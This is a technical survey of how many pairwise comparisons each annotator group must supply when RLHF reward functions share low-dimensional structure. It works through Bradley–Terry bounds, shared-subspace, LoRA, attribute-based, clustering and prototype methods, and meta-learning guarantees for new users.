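# How many comparisons each group must supply when groups share a low-dimensional reward structure

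## The model, the groups and the quantity being bounded

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its responses. An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one. The developer fits a reward function, which scores responses, to many such comparisons and then trains the model to produce responses that score highly. The standard procedure fits a single reward function to everyone's comparisons, as if all annotators wanted the same thing.

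A developer can fit a separate reward function for each group, where a group is any source of preferences whose identity the dataset records with each comparison, whether one person or many people under one label. Each group must then supply enough comparisons to determine a whole reward function on its own. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gave one of the earliest analyses of a way to reduce that number. Suppose the groups' reward functions differ only in how they mix a few shared components. The developer can then estimate the components from all the groups' comparisons together, and each group's own comparisons only have to determine its mixture. There are proved answers to how many comparisons each group must still supply, but stating them requires some notation.

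### From comparisons to a reward function

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain for readers trained in statistics. The model assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward R(x, y), and that the outcome of a comparison depends only on the gap between two rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₀) = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

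When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. The response with the higher reward has a 73% chance of winning if the gap is 1 and a 95% chance if the gap is 3. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change these probabilities, so comparisons can be used to estimate only the differences between rewards, not their absolute levels.

The theory then assumes that rewards are linear. A pretrained language model turns a prompt and response into a list of d numbers, the feature vector φ(x, y), and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, θ·φ(x, y), where θ holds the d reward weights. The reward gap between two responses is then θ·X, where X = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₀) is the difference of their feature vectors, and fitting θ becomes an ordinary logistic regression on X. If two responses have the same value on some feature, comparing them yields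 no direct information about that feature's weight.

Liu and colleagues list d as 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. The running example here uses a modest d = 1,000.

### What one group must supply

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bounded the estimation error for a single group. They hold the features fixed and learn only the weights, which is a simplification because developers often train the rest of the network too. The group supplies n comparisons, and the developer picks the weights θ̂ that make the observed choices most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate). With high probability, the squared error of θ̂ is at most a constant times d/n, plus a small term that depends on the probability required.

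Twice as many features require twice as many comparisons. In the running example, bringing d/n down to 0.01 takes 100,000 comparisons from the one group. That figure leaves out the constant, which can be large because it includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards the model allows. If the maximum length of a feature vector times the maximum length of a weight vector is 3, the factor is about 490. The factor arises because σ flattens out when rewards are far apart. Annotators then nearly always pick the same response, so their choices reveal little about the size of the gap. The d/n rate therefore describes how the number of comparisons scales with the number of features, but it is a poor guide to an annotation budget.

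The error in this result is not the plain distance between θ̂ and θ. Zhu and colleagues use a covariance-weighted norm. Let Σ be the average, over the n comparisons, of the matrix XXᵀ, and let e = θ̂ − θ be the error in the weights. The squared norm is

‖e‖²_Σ = eᵀΣe = the average of (e·X)² over the n comparisons.

Since e·X is the mistake in the predicted reward gap for one pair, the norm is the typical mistake over the pairs that the group compared. An error in a direction along which no compared pair differed adds nothing to the norm. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) still uses a norm of the same kind and takes the square root of d/n as the standard rate when nothing is hidden from the learner.

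A small average mistake on the compared pairs is not yet what a developer wants, which is a model that gives good responses. The relevant quantity is suboptimality: the average reward of the best policy minus that of the learned one, where a policy is a rule for choosing responses to prompts. To get from reward error to suboptimality, let w be the average feature vector of the responses that the best policy would give. An error e in the weights misjudges the value of that policy by e·w, and a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) gives

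|e·w| ≤ ‖e‖_Σ × ‖Σ^(−1/2) w‖.

The last factor, the coverage coefficient, is small when the compared pairs varied a lot in the direction of w and large when they hardly varied in that direction. Suboptimality is at most a constant times the coverage coefficient times √(d/n), so halving this bound takes four times as many comparisons.

The coverage coefficient can be unbounded even when the missing information is irrelevant to the choice. Suppose two responses have feature vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison between them has the difference (0, 1) or its negative, so the data contain no information about the first feature, and the coefficient of the first response is unbounded. But the first feature doesn't affect the choice, because both responses share it. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting a reference vector from w. With (1, 0) as the reference, the coefficient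 is at most 1.

The guarantee also depends on how the developer uses the fitted reward. Choosing the response with the highest fitted score can fail, because a response that the group rarely compared can get an inflated score by chance and then be chosen. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible responses in which this policy's expected suboptimality is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Their remedy, pessimism, is to rate each policy by its lowest plausible value given the data. On the same problem, the pessimistic policy's suboptimality falls in proportion to 1/√n.

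They also proved that no method can do better than this by more than a constant factor. For d above 6 and n large enough, every method has some problem on which its suboptimality is at least on the order of the coverage coefficient times √(d/n). *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) derives another worst-case limit, which also depends on coverage and dimension, for all methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons. With one group, then, the number of comparisons needed is proportional to d, the number of weights to learn, as parameter counting would suggest.

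### Many groups, one subspace

Now let there be M groups, each supplying n comparisons, with group m having its own reward weights θₘ. Nothing so far links one group's weights to another's. Zhong and colleagues link them by assuming that

θₘ = Uαₘ.

Here U is a table of d rows and r columns, the same for every group, with r much smaller than d, and αₘ is a list of r numbers specific to group m. All the groups' reward weights therefore lie in one r-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional space, and αₘ determines group m's position in that subspace. With r = 5, the directions might represent brevity, caution, warmth and so on, but they need not have names, and the developer does not know U in advance. This arrangement is now common in work on personalisation. For instance, Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, gives all users one learned representation and each user a short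 list of coefficients.

A developer with such data has three options. Separate estimation fits each group's d weights using only that group's comparisons. Joint estimation fits one U and all the αₘ together, choosing the values that make all the groups' recorded choices most probable. Merging ignores which group each comparison came from and fits one set of weights to all the data. The table shows how many parameters each option must estimate when d = 1,000, r = 5 and M = 2,000.

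| Approach | Numbers to estimate | In the example | Per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimation | Md | 2,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Joint estimation | about dr + Mr | 15,000 | 7.5 |
| Merging | d | 1,000 | 0.5 |

(The "about" is there because rotating U and counter-rotating the coefficients leaves every θₘ unchanged, which removes r² = 25 numbers from the 15,000.)

For joint estimation, the count per group is dr/M + r. The first term is each group's share of the numbers that describe the subspace, and it shrinks as more groups join. The second term counts the group's own coefficients and stays the same however many groups there are. With 5 groups, the count is 1,005 per group, so joint estimation does not reduce it. With 100 groups it is 55, and with 2,000 it is 7.5, of which 5 are the group's own coefficients.

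Counting parameters suggests, but does not prove, that a group that needed 100,000 comparisons would need only 750. The smaller figure comes from replacing d with 7.5 in the single-group result.

One reason is that the count divides the work of estimating U evenly among the groups, but the data may not support an even split. Suppose 1,999 of the groups need only four of the five directions and a single group uses the fifth. The total is still about 15,000, but that one group must locate a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space from its own comparisons, which is roughly as hard as separate estimation. Any proof that sharing reduces the number of comparisons needed must therefore assume something about how much the groups differ. Kang shows for personalised learning that a condition of this kind is necessary and sufficient for the fastest rates.

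Another reason is that even a small error in the estimated subspace U carries over to every group's weights, and no choice of coefficients can correct it. The theorems that establish a saving have to control this error, and they include extra factors of r and conditions on n that don't appear in the count.

### Why not merge?

Merging the groups requires far fewer comparisons, but it estimates the wrong thing. Zhong and colleagues show this with two groups and three options. Half the population gives A a reward of 1, B a reward of 1/2 and C a reward of 0. The other half swaps the rewards for A and C, so B is the obvious compromise.

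A beats B 62% of the time in the first group and 38% of the time in the second, so A wins exactly half of these comparisons in the merged data. The other two pairs cancel in the same way, and the fitted reward gives all three options the same score. More merged data cannot help, because merging removes the group identities needed to single out B. In a finite sample, random variation will make the fitted reward favour one option, and if that option is A or C, one group gets nothing.

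Keeping the identities recovers both groups' rewards, but the developer still has to say what counts as a good outcome for everyone together. Call the average reward that a group gets from a policy that policy's value to the group. Zhong and colleagues consider three objectives for choosing a single policy that serves all the groups:

- The Utilitarian objective is the average of the groups' values.
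- The Nash objective is their geometric mean (the M-th root of their product), which falls steeply when any one group's value approaches zero.
- The Egalitarian objective is the value to the worst-off group.

Option A has value 1 to one group and 0 to the other, C has these values reversed, and B has value 1/2 to both. All three have a Utilitarian average of 1/2, so even a developer who knows both reward functions exactly has no Utilitarian reason to prefer B. Under the Nash and Egalitarian objectives, B scores 1/2 while A and C score 0. The case for B therefore depends on the choice of objective as well as on good estimation. It also depends on comparing only policies that always give the same response to the same prompt, as Zhong and colleagues do in the reward-based part of their analysis. A policy that chose A or C with equal probability would have an average value of 1/2 to each group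 and would tie with B on all three objectives.

Merging also fails outside this symmetric case. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to merged comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another one drawn at random. Their result assumes unlimited data and a reward that can take any value on each response, so the failure is not caused by sampling noise or an overly simple model. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof and explain that Borda count usually favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones.

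The merged fit can favor compromise too much as well as too little. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and one third mildly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 4/3 and medium ones have 1, but the merged fit ranks medium first. Shirali and colleagues also proved that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from comparisons that carry no information about who made them. The merged ranking also depends on which responses the dataset pairs. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 19 Pew surveys and found that changing how often each answer option comes up for comparison could reorder the ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions.

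With several groups, two quantities need bounding. The first is the reward error for each group m, ‖θ̂ₘ − θₘ‖, measured in the norm built from that group's own comparisons, with covariance matrix Σₘ. The second is suboptimality, which becomes the welfare of the best policy minus the welfare of the learned one, under the developer's chosen objective. The coverage coefficient that connects the two is now the largest of the groups' coefficients, so a single group whose comparisons miss the responses that matter can weaken the guarantee for every group. If a group has fewer than d comparisons, where d is 1,000 in the running example, Σₘ has no inverse and the group's coverage coefficient is undefined unless the analyst adds a small correction to the matrix.

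## Upper bounds under other forms of sharing

Zhong and colleagues proved an upper bound for joint estimation when rewards are linear in fixed features, every group's reward weights lie in one r-dimensional space, and the dataset labels each comparison with its group. Leaving out constants, their bound for the pessimistic policy is, with probability at least 1 − δ,

suboptimality ≤ coverage coefficient × √( r²/n + r²d log(d)/(Mn) + log(M/δ)/n ).

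The sum under the root bounds the squared error in each group's reward weights. Without the logarithms it is 37.5/n in the running example with 2,000 groups, compared with 1,000/n for separate estimation. The theorem requires n to be well above d. It also assumes diversity, which means that the groups' coefficients together span all r directions of the subspace, none of them weakly.

Some common cases fall outside this theorem. A developer may retrain the network that produces the features, may have records of annotators' ages and education but no natural groups, or may suspect that users fall into a few distinct types. Each case has its own upper bound, with different conditions and sometimes a slower rate.

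### Low-rank updates to a pretrained reward model

Developers often adjust a pretrained network with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a weight matrix fixed and learns a correction to add to it. The correction is the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one, so it has far fewer parameters than the full matrix. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, analysed a version in which all groups share the tall matrix and each group has its own short one.

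Suppose the weight matrix is d × s. Group m's correction is BWₘ, where B is d × r and common to all groups, and Wₘ is r × s and specific to the group. Placing all M corrections side by side gives a d × Ms matrix, and the low-rank constraint limits the rank of this whole matrix to at most r. Ordinary LoRA constrains each group's correction separately, so two groups' corrections could both have rank r and still have no direction in common.

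Here the groups share the r directions in which the pretrained weights may move, and the reward can be any smooth function of those weights. In a shared representation, by contrast, every group's reward is a weighted sum of the same r learned features. In the linear case (s = 1), the model becomes θₘ = θ₀ + Uαₘ, where θ₀ holds the pretrained weights. θ₀ can represent tastes common to all groups without using any of the r directions. The true corrections don't have to be low-rank, because the theorem includes terms for the part that a rank-r fit misses.

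The method first picks the corrections that make all the recorded choices most probable. It then chooses each group's policy pessimistically, over a ball of plausible corrections around that group's estimate, with reward measured relative to a reference policy. For s = 1, the guarantee for group m is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

suboptimality ≤ C √( r(d + M)·L / (Mnν) + (r + log(M/δ)) / n + √(T/M) / ν + bₘ ),

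where L is a logarithmic factor. C has to absorb the coverage coefficient, since the single-group lower bound rules out any guarantee that ignores coverage.

The first term is the cost of estimating the shared matrix. The parameter count per group, r(d + M)/M, is 7.5 in the running example with 2,000 groups. This count is divided by ν, which measures how strongly the groups use the weakest of the r leading directions. To compute ν, square the r-th singular value of the stacked true corrections and divide by M. If no group's correction is longer than 1, ν is at most 1/r, so the first term in the example is at least 37.5/n before the logarithm. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe a large ν as low diversity because the leading directions then dominate all the others, but a large ν also requires the groups to be well spread out within those r directions. The second term is the cost of estimating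 the group's own r coefficients.

The other two terms do not shrink as n grows. T is the total squared size of the part of the groups' corrections that the best rank-r approximation misses, and bₘ is group m's share of it. Both are zero if the corrections have rank r exactly. Otherwise they keep the bound from approaching zero, and it can stay large even when T/M is small because T/M is under two square roots. For example, if the average squared misfit T/M is 0.0001 and ν = 0.2, the bound stays above 0.22C however many comparisons the groups supply.

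Liu, Wang and colleagues also convert the theorem into a sample complexity, ignoring this floor. They say the number of comparisons each group needs to reach suboptimality ε is proportional to r(d + Ms)/(Mε), but the square root in the theorem implies ε² in the denominator, not ε.

The saving from sharing B depends heavily on s. For a square 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix with r = 5 and 2,000 groups, full fine-tuning learns 1,000,000 numbers per group, ordinary LoRA 10,000 and the shared version 5,002.5. Sharing only about halves the LoRA count because each group still has to learn its own 5 × 1,000 matrix. The figure of 7.5 applies only when a single vector of weights varies between groups.

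This approach suits a developer who is training the network itself and expects groups to depart from a common model in similar directions. The theorem assumes that training finds the most probable corrections, which gradient descent may not do. It also assumes that n exceeds a minimum per-group sample size, above which the data reliably distinguish any two candidate reward functions. Liu, Wang and colleagues give no general formula for that minimum.

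### Rewards that depend on a person's attributes

Splitting annotators by age, education and country at once can produce thousands of groups with a handful of comparisons each. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, avoid fixed groups by describing each person with a list z of p attributes. Their method, LoCo-RLHF, models the reward as

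R(x, y; z) = zᵀΘφ(x, y),

where Θ is an unknown matrix with p rows, d columns and rank r.

The reward weights still lie in a shared subspace. Θ factors as VUᵀ, where V is p × r and U is d × r. A person's reward weights are then U(Vᵀz), so the r coefficients are Vᵀz, and the attributes determine them completely. The model needs less data because it doesn't estimate separate coefficients for each person, but it gives two people with the same attributes the same reward function even if their choices disagree. If z records only which group a person belongs to, p equals M and the model is the one Zhong and colleagues studied.

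The matrix has r(p + d) − r² free numbers. With 20 attributes in the running example, that is 5,075, against 20,000 for an unrestricted Θ. Lee and colleagues count all comparisons together, so their N is Mn in the notation used here. Up to a constant, their bound is

suboptimality ≤ coverage coefficient × √( (r(p + d) + log(1/δ)) / (Mn) ).

With 2,000 people who each supply n comparisons, r(p + d)/M is 2.55. This is below r = 5 only because the attributes replace the individual coefficients. If the attributes are just 2,000 group labels, the figure rises to 7.5. Lee and colleagues say their rate in that case matches the exact shared-subspace bound, although that bound has r² where theirs has r. They bound the average suboptimality over the people the policy will serve, so a small group could do much worse than the bound.

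The algorithm splits the comparisons into two parts:

1. It uses the first part to fit Θ as a product of two thin matrices, updating each in turn by gradient descent. The fit gives an estimated r-dimensional subspace for the attributes and another for the features.
2. It rewrites Θ in coordinates aligned with these subspaces and sets to zero the block that lies outside both. It then refits the remaining r(p + d) − r² numbers by logistic regression on the second part of the data.
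3. It builds a confidence set around the refitted numbers and chooses the pessimistic policy.

The discarded block is a product of two estimation errors, so it is very small when both errors are small. The algorithm keeps the blocks that lie inside one estimated subspace and outside the other, which lets the second step correct most of a small error in the subspaces. A method that freezes the subspace after estimating it cannot make this correction.

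The proof needs a starting matrix already close to Θ, since gradient descent on the two factors is guaranteed to reach the right answer only from there. Lee and colleagues start from the unrestricted fit, which is close to Θ only if there is enough data to estimate all pd numbers roughly. The low-rank assumption was supposed to avoid the need for that much data.

The displayed rate also omits a term from the discarded block. This term is proportional to 1/(Mn), so it shrinks faster than the rest, but its constant contains the inverse square of the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix with pd rows. If attribute and feature vectors have length at most 1, that eigenvalue is at most 4/(pd), or 0.0002 in the example, and its inverse square is at least 25 million. The method may work well long before the omitted term becomes negligible, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

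Lee and colleagues consider two kinds of deployment. In the first, the policy receives the user's attributes and can answer each person differently. In the second, it receives only the prompt and must give everyone the same response to it, and the users may differ from the people who supplied the comparisons. Their example is a model trained on college students' feedback and then used by preschool children. A reward function fitted without attributes would favour the students' tastes. LoCo-RLHF instead averages the fitted reward over the attributes of the people who will use the model. Because the reward is linear in z, this is equivalent to using the users' average attributes for each prompt, so the developer must know or estimate those averages. The training data must also vary enough in the relevant attributes. If every annotator is about 20, the data contain almost no information about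 how age changes preferences, and the coverage coefficient is very large.

The simulations are much smaller than the running example. Lee and colleagues used 20 attributes, 29 features and a true rank of 3, which leaves 138 free numbers out of 580, and between 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons in total. They compared their policy with two that fit all 580 numbers, a greedy policy, which maximises the fitted reward, and a pessimistic one. Their policy had the lowest average suboptimality in every setting, over 20 repetitions of each. Its lead grew as they made the data more lopsided by devoting more of the comparisons to the same two responses. When they varied the true rank, suboptimality was nearly zero at rank 1, and the lead narrowed as the rank rose to 5. The algorithm did best when it used all the data for both steps, without the split that the proof requires, so they used that version in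 the remaining experiments. In a separate test, a penalised-likelihood criterion recovered the true rank more reliably as the sample grew.

Lee and colleagues also used PersonalLLM, a benchmark in which ten reward models score eight responses to each prompt. They used the ten scores as features, and their method again beat both alternatives. When they added irrelevant noise features, the method's performance stayed stable while that of the alternatives got worse. But they generated the users' attributes and the low-rank matrix themselves, so the results show how well the method exploits a known low-rank structure and are not evidence that human preferences have one.

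LoCo-RLHF is the better choice when the recorded attributes predict preferences well and each person supplies few comparisons, or when the developer expects the population to change.

### Sorting users into clusters

Many datasets identify the annotator but record nothing else about them. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a method that sorts M users into K clusters and learns one reward function for each. The method chooses the reward functions and the cluster assignments together to maximise the probability of all the recorded choices. Each user ends up in the cluster whose reward function best explains their choices. The developer has to choose K but does not have to specify what the clusters stand for.

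Their Theorem 3.4 bounds the suboptimality averaged over users. Leaving out constants and the coverage requirement, the bound is

( log(K/δ) / n + rK·log(n/r) / n + D² )^(1/4).

The first term accounts for choosing one of K labels for each user from that user's n comparisons. It grows logarithmically in K, so going from 5 clusters to 50 adds little. The second term accounts for estimating K reward functions with r weights each. It does not account for learning the r features, so the bound assumes they are known.

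D measures how much users' preferences differ from those of their cluster. Each reward function assigns an average log-probability to a user's choices and another to the choices of the whole cluster. The user's label discrepancy is the largest difference between these two averages for any allowed reward function, and D is the average discrepancy over users. D is zero if everyone in a cluster has the same preferences, and large if a cluster combines people who want long answers with people who want short ones. More comparisons from the same people do not reduce it.

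Raising K makes the second term larger and usually makes D smaller. Suppose r = 5, each user supplies 1,000 comparisons, and D is 0.3 with one cluster, 0.1 with five and 0.05 with twenty. Ignoring the logarithms, the sum inside the brackets is about 0.095, 0.035 and 0.103 respectively, so five clusters give the best bound. Nearly all of the bound comes from mismatch with one cluster and from estimation error with twenty. More data per user favours more clusters.

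The fourth root makes the bound shrink slowly. Even with no mismatch, halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons, rather than the four times as many a square-root bound would require. With r = K = 5, and ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing the bound to 0.1 takes 250,000 comparisons per user. The parameter count for joint estimation with 2,000 groups suggests 750 for the same target.

The rate is slower because the analysis allows for clusters whose single reward function may not be exactly right for any member. When a model contains the true reward function, the fitted function's shortfall in average log-probability shrinks like 1/n, and the reward error is roughly the square root of that shortfall. Without that assumption, the general argument that still works guarantees only that the shortfall shrinks like 1/√n, which gives an error bound of order n^(−1/4).

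The second term also looks too large. K reward functions have rK weights in total, and all Mn comparisons help to estimate them, so parameter counting suggests rK/(Mn). The theorem's term is rK/n, which does not shrink as users join. If each user has a separate cluster, with K = M = 2,000, the term is 10,000/n, even though each user has only five weights to estimate from n comparisons. The theorem expresses the trade-off between variance and mismatch, but it does not prove that clustering reduces the number of comparisons per user.

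The clustering method of Park and colleagues does not use pessimism either. A guarantee for such a method requires data that cover every response that might score highly under the fitted reward, not just the responses of the best policy.

Clustering is still sensible when users belong to a few distinct types, particularly if the developer can train and maintain only K policies. It also doesn't require the types to have anything in common. Ten clusters can have ten unrelated sets of reward weights, which no five-dimensional subspace could represent.

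### Blending prototypes

A user who is partly one type and partly another fits no cluster well. In *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) replace clusters with K prototypes and let each user be a weighted average of them, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. In the version for which they prove bounds, each user has an ideal point in the feature space and prefers the response closer to it. A linear map, shared by all users and learned from their comparisons, determines how to measure distance. The prototypes are also ideal points, and a user with all the weight on one prototype is equivalent to a member of a cluster.

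Expanding the squared distances shows how this relates to a shared subspace. The reward gap between two responses with feature vectors φ₁ and φ₀ is

−(φ₁ᵀSφ₁ − φ₀ᵀSφ₀) + X·(Qw),

where X = φ₁ − φ₀, S is a d × d matrix that comes from the map, Q is a d × K matrix and w holds the user's K weights. The second part has the same form as the shared-subspace model, with Q in place of U and w in place of the group coefficients. The first part is the same for every user, but it adds about d² numbers to learn.

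Chen and colleagues bound how much worse the fitted model predicts new comparisons by the same users than the best model of this form would. If the entries of S and Q are of constant size, the gap is at most, up to logarithms,

√( (d² + Kd + KM) / (Mn) ).

Once there are around d² users, this becomes √(K/n), so each user needs a number of comparisons proportional to K, rather than to d, the number of coordinates that an unrestricted ideal point has. In the running example, that takes around a million users. With 2,000 users and K = 5, the count per user is 507.5, of which 500 is the user's share of S. With a million users, it is about 6.

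The theorem assumes that annotators compare responses whose feature vectors are uniformly distributed on a sphere, which is unlikely to be true of a pretrained model's features. It also bounds prediction loss rather than suboptimality. This is a weaker goal, which is why the theorem has no diversity condition or coverage coefficient. If only one user in 2,000 cares about some direction, a poor estimate of that direction hardly changes the average loss, even though the resulting policy may be bad for that user.

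In simulations where users were blends of prototypes, a model with several prototypes was 7% more accurate than a model with one. PAL suits a service with very many users whose tastes lie between a few extremes, if the goal is prediction. It cannot represent someone more extreme than every prototype, because a weighted average always lies within the range of the points it averages.

The table gives all four results in the common notation. The rates omit constants, logarithms and coverage coefficients, and the parameter counts use d = 1,000, r = 5, M = 2,000, K = 5 and p = 20.

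| Method | Assumption | Parameters per group | Error rate | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared LoRA (Liu, Wang and colleagues) | Corrections to a pretrained model lie close to one r-dimensional subspace | dr/M + r = 7.5 (one weight vector) | √( r(d + M)/(Mnν) + r/n + √(T/M)/ν + bₘ ) | Groups use all r directions, and little lies outside them |
| LoCo-RLHF (Lee and colleagues) | Attributes determine reward weights through a rank-r matrix | about r(p + d)/M = 2.55 | √( r(p + d)/(Mn) ), averaged over people | Informative attributes and a starting estimate close to the truth |
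| Clusters (Park and colleagues) | Users fall into K types | rK/M = 0.0125, plus a cluster label (features given) | ( rK/n + D² )^(1/4), averaged over users | Similar preferences within each cluster |
| PAL (Chen and colleagues) | Each user's ideal point is a blend of K prototypes | about d²/M + dK/M + K = 507.5 | √( (d² + Kd + KM)/(Mn) ), for prediction loss | Around d² users for the full saving |

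## Bounds for a group or user who was not in the training data

A developer who has learned reward functions for 2,000 groups will soon have users who belong to none of them. Refitting the shared subspace and every group's coefficients for each new user would take a lot of computation. If the new user's reward weights lie in the shared subspace, the developer can keep the existing estimate of that subspace and learn only the new user's coefficients.

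The developer first runs joint estimation on the earlier groups and keeps the estimated table of directions, Û. The developer then holds Û fixed and fits r coefficients to the newcomer's comparisons by logistic regression. In the running example, this reduces the number of unknowns from 1,000 to five. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn, because the system uses the earlier data to learn how to learn about a new person quickly. Below, n₀ is the number of comparisons the newcomer supplies, while M and n still describe the earlier groups.

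### Two sources of error

The estimate Û never matches the true U exactly. In the simplest case, r = 1, the shared subspace is a line, and the estimated line is tilted slightly away from it. The newcomer's true weights lie on the true line, but the developer can only choose points on the estimated one. The distance from the true weights to the nearest such point is the inherited error, and it equals the length of the true weights times the sine of the angle between the lines. It depends on the earlier groups' data but not on the newcomer's, so more comparisons from the newcomer would not reduce it. With more dimensions, the inherited error is at most the length of the true weights times the sine of the largest angle between the two subspaces.

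The coefficient error comes from estimating r numbers from n₀ noisy comparisons, and its square is proportional to r/n₀.

Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, proved a bound with these two parts for learners that observe noisy numerical scores instead of comparisons. Let s be the sine of the largest angle. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the squared error in the newcomer's weights is at most

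s² + r/n₀.

Learning from scratch gives a bound of d/n₀, so the frozen subspace helps when s² is well below d/n₀ and can hurt when s² is well above it. Tripuraneni and colleagues connect the harmful case to "negative transfer" in deep learning, where training on old tasks makes a model worse at a new one. How much the newcomer gains depends on how fast s² falls as the earlier groups supply data.

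### Guarantees that depend on the number of groups

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, modelled the training tasks and any new task as random draws from the same probability distribution over related tasks, called the environment. The learner searches for a hypothesis space (a set of candidate functions) that contains a good function for each of many sampled tasks. Baxter showed that, under certain restrictions, a space that works well on enough training tasks will also work well on new tasks from the same environment. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (1998) gives the example of handwritten character recognition, where one way of preprocessing the images suits every character. In reward learning, choosing a hypothesis space means choosing Û, because Û limits the newcomer to reward functions built from its r columns.

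An earlier Baxter paper, *Learning Model Bias* (1995), bounds the number of examples that each of M tasks needs by a constant times (a + b/M). The parameter count per group for joint estimation has the same form, with a = r and b = dr.

That saving applies to tasks in the training set. *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015) bounds the error for both those tasks and new ones. The bounds are on the excess loss, which is the difference between the loss, measured from 0 to 1, and the lowest loss that any shared representation in the chosen class could achieve. For tasks in the training set, the excess loss is typically of order 1/√(Mn) + 1/√n, where the first term is the error from learning the representation. For a new task with n examples of its own, it is of order 1/√M + 1/√n.

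For a newcomer, the error from learning the representation no longer falls as n, the number of comparisons per group, grows. When newcomers are random draws from a population, each earlier group counts as a single observation of that population, however many comparisons it supplies. One term in the newcomer bound is √(8 ln(4/δ)/M), where M is the number of earlier groups and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With 2,000 groups and δ = 0.05, this term is 0.13.

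For a linear shared subspace, Tripuraneni and colleagues showed that this bound is r√d/√M + √(r/n₀), up to logarithmic factors. In the running example, the first term is about 3.5, so the bound is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take 2.5 million groups.

The approach of Maurer and colleagues has the advantage of not assuming that any shared representation fits the groups well. But random sampling of groups cannot by itself support a much better rate. In the earlier example, only one group in 2,000 uses the fifth direction, so a random sample of 2,000 groups has a 37% chance of missing it. If the sample misses it, no number of comparisons from those groups can reveal it, and one newcomer in 2,000 will need that direction and get a poor reward function. The expected error is therefore at least of order 1/M, even with unlimited data from every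 earlier group.

### What diversity adds

*Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020) replaces the random-sampling assumption with the condition that the earlier groups' coefficients span all r directions about evenly. This means that ν, the shared LoRA bound's measure of the weakest direction, must be of order 1/r, which is near its maximum. The rare fifth direction violates this condition.

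Diversity turns a small average error on the earlier groups into a small inherited error for anyone in the subspace. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Joint estimation fits about dr + Mr numbers to Mn observations, so the average squared error per group is about (dr + Mr)/(Mn), or dr/(Mn) + r/n.
2. Any part of a group's true weights that lies outside Û counts towards that group's error.
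3. Suppose Û misses some direction of the true subspace by s. The groups' coefficients have an average squared size of at least ν along that direction, so the average error must be at least νs².
4. Therefore s² is at most the average error divided by ν. With ν = 1/r, it is at most r²d/(Mn) + r²/n.

Du and colleagues obtain a bound of this form for any fixed newcomer in the subspace, with an added r/n₀ term for the newcomer's coefficients. Every comparison from every earlier group now helps, and the newcomer need not resemble a typical earlier group.

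Their main theorem gives a better rate for a random newcomer whose coefficients favour no direction. It removes the extra factor of r, so the expected error is at most of order dr/(Mn) + r/n₀. The theorem covers only newcomers who supply no more data than a constant multiple of n, so the r/n₀ term absorbs the r/n from step 1.

The theorem also requires the earlier groups' examples to vary in every direction that the newcomer's do, and n, the number of comparisons from each earlier group, to be well above d. In the running example, each earlier group would have to supply well over 1,000 comparisons, which is roughly where separate estimation starts to work, so under this theorem the newcomer gets most of the saving.

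Du and colleagues prove a similar bound for general representation functions, not only linear subspaces of fixed rank. A measure of the functions' complexity replaces dr in this bound. In another result, they replace the limit on rank with a penalty on large weights. The frozen representation then improves on learning from scratch if the earlier groups' weights are concentrated in a few directions, even if small amounts lie in many others. This result assumes that the newcomer's weights follow the same pattern.

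Tripuraneni and colleagues avoid the large minimum per-group sample with a different estimator. For each example with feature vector x and score y, they compute the matrix y²xxᵀ, then average these matrices over all the data and keep the r leading eigenvectors. A group's scores tend to be large in magnitude when x points in a direction the group cares about, so the average gives those directions extra weight. If the features are Gaussian, the expected average is 2Γ plus a multiple of the identity matrix, where Γ is the average of θₘθₘᵀ over the groups. The r leading eigenvectors of this expected matrix span exactly the shared subspace.

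For evenly spread groups, this estimator gives an s² of order r²d/(Mn), without the r²/n term from the argument above. The bound therefore depends on the total number of scores, Mn, which must exceed about r²d, or 25,000 in the running example. Each group may supply only a few scores, far too few to recover its own weights.

The estimator does not work for comparisons. If the outcome y of a comparison is recorded as +1 or −1, then y² is always 1, so the average is the ordinary covariance matrix of the features and contains no information about what anyone prefers. A method for comparisons has to use the group identities, as joint estimation does.

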